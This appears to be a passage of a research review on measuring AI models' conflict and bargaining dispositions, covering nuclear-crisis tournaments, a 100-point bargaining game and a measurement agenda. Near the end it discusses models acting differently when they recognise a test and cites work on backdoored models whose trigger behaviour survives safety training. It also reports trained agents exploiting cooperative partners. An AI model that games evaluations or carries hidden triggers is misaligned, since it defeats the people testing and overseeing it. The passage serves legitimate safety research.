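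The tournament of nuclear crises described earlier, from Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, has several of the five features. On each turn, two models, usually from different companies, each announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Actions occasionally went further than the model had intended, and only that model knew this was an accident. Each side therefore had private information and usually faced an opponent that had been trained separately.

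In 21 games, no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the scoring may be one reason. The side with more territory won, and one side's gain was the other's loss, so a concession lost points and gained none. The models also could not propose a division of the territory or sign a contract. The result shows that these models do not yield readily in a contest, but a game with no shared surplus cannot show whether they would miss a deal that benefited both sides.

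Deadlines had a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline. Its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale that ends at 1,000. A researcher who tested only open-ended crises would have thought the model very restrained. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines and the scenarios, because only some scenarios had a deadline. In the 100-point game, an experimenter could add a deadline and leave everything else unchanged.

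The tournament also included one game between each model and a copy of itself. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude reached the nuclear stage on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. One game per model is too few to estimate the difference between self-play and cross-play.

In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model answers a single multiple-choice question and has no opponent, so bargaining cannot break down. A test of bargaining also needs to allow conditional offers, as one of their checks shows. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, the models proposed to cooperate on certain conditions, but the original questions had only let them choose between cooperating and not cooperating.

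The table compares these designs with the five requirements.

| | Private information | Offers | Costly outside option | Commitments | Partners that trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Value of the items | Yes | No deal pays zero | Accepted proposals bind; messages do not | No |
| Schmid and colleagues | Quality of the product | Through moves only | −1 in the grid game | Agreements always bind | No |
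| Diplomacy | Intentions | In versions with messages | War, but at no cost to the group | None | Possible |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Intentions and accidents | Announcements only | Escalation, but victory depends on territory | None | Yes |

### Measuring the agents themselves

When AI agents go to war in an experiment, the cause may be the situation or the agents' own dispositions. *Measurement Research Agenda* (Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2024) sets out a plan to measure these dispositions. It lists properties that could make an AI system more likely to start or escalate a catastrophic conflict, including spite, vengefulness, a preference for risk, and a tendency to make large threats, to escalate, or to punish wrongdoers disproportionately. The list also includes the lack of useful abilities, such as the ability to find a deal that benefits everyone.

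The 100-point game could help detect some of these. Suppose two tough agents can see each other's costs, and one is offered 45 points. It expects 40 from war, so it would accept if it cared only about its own points. Refusing lowers its expected score by 5 points and its partner's by 15. An agent that refuses may be spiteful, or it may be punishing an unequal offer to get better ones in future.

An experimenter could separate these motives by letting a random device choose the division. An agent that still refuses probably objects to its partner's gain, whereas one that refuses only divisions its partner chose is punishing the partner. The experimenter could then hide the refusal from all future partners. Punishment that continues when it cannot deter anyone looks more like vengefulness.

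Taylor also wants researchers to test the measurements. Two methods meant to measure the same property should give similar results, and small changes in wording should not change those results much. If the results of two methods differ, researchers should find out which method better predicts a model's behaviour in a new setting.

The agenda describes experiments by Maxime Riché on how bargaining habits carry over from training to other situations. He was training models to act selfishly in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, then testing them in settings where a selfish agent may do better by cooperating. He was also training models to act spitefully for a spiteful user, to see whether they would remain spiteful without such instructions. These experiments address how an agent becomes stubborn or cruel, a question the 100-point game leaves open.

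### Would the results apply when the stakes are real?

Losing 40 points in an experiment carries far lower stakes than losing a war. Taylor accepts that researchers cannot yet simulate high-stakes conflicts realistically enough to confirm that their measurements predict behaviour in them, and may never be able to. She suggests checking how well the measurements predict behaviour across the settings that researchers can test.

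Experimenters could describe the same 100 points as a computing budget, a river's water or a disputed province, and the frequency of war would probably change. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The rate of war in a small game is therefore not a forecast. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to other settings. If hiding the costs leads to more wars in every version of the story, and adding a contract leads to fewer, the theory has passed a real test.

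Experiments could also test whether higher war costs make war less likely. If every war cost in the private, one-offer version were halved, to 5 and 20, theory predicts that a quarter of episodes would still end in war. If agents fought less often when the costs were higher, that would be some evidence against the fear that very destructive conflicts are as likely as mild ones.

### Would models behave differently if they recognised a test?

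A language model that recognises a test might act more peacefully than it would in reality, to make a good impression, or more aggressively, because nobody can get hurt. The nuclear simulations may overstate aggression for this second reason, since Payne made his scenarios deliberately artificial and had the models play leaders, some with bold or unpredictable characters.

The first possibility is more dangerous, because a system could pass every test and then behave differently in use. Taylor says this problem may emerge in more advanced systems. She also cites Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who studied models trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Later safety training on prompts without the phrase did not always remove the behaviour, and tests that never included the phrase would have missed it.

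Experimenters can make a test harder for models to recognize by placing the game inside ordinary work, such as two purchasing agents dividing a shared discount. They can also tell some models that they are in a test, tell others that they are not, and compare the results. A large difference would show that the test is unreliable, but a small one would not show that it is reliable, because a model may not believe what it is told. Small agents trained from scratch avoid this problem because they are trained only on the game. They are suitable for testing the theory, but not for certifying a commercial model.

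### Could the test teach coercion?

An agent trained to maximise its points in the 100-point game will learn to make risky demands when it is tough and, if it can, to lock in before its partner does. It may also learn to single out partners it can exploit. Cao and colleagues trained a self-interested agent in a community of ten in which five partners were prosocial. When the agent could make proposals but could not tell its partners apart, it took 82 per cent of the reward available to it from the prosocial ones. It took almost all of that reward when each partner had a name tag.

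A developer can test a finished model without training it on the game, and so can measure coercion without rewarding it. Using a measurement as a training signal also greatly reduces its value as a measurement, Taylor notes, because the model may learn to do well on the test without losing the underlying tendency. Researchers who need to train agents can use small ones that have no abilities outside the game.

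Some developers will still want to train a capable model to bargain well. A model that gives in to every threat would be easy to exploit, but Taylor asks whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive, and whether training can improve its ability to cooperate without improving its ability to escalate. Until researchers have answers, a developer could test how punitive the model is and how well it can escalate, both before and after such training, using partners it has not met. The developer could then identify a model that reaches more deals only because its partners have become more afraid of it, since its share would rise while theirs fell.
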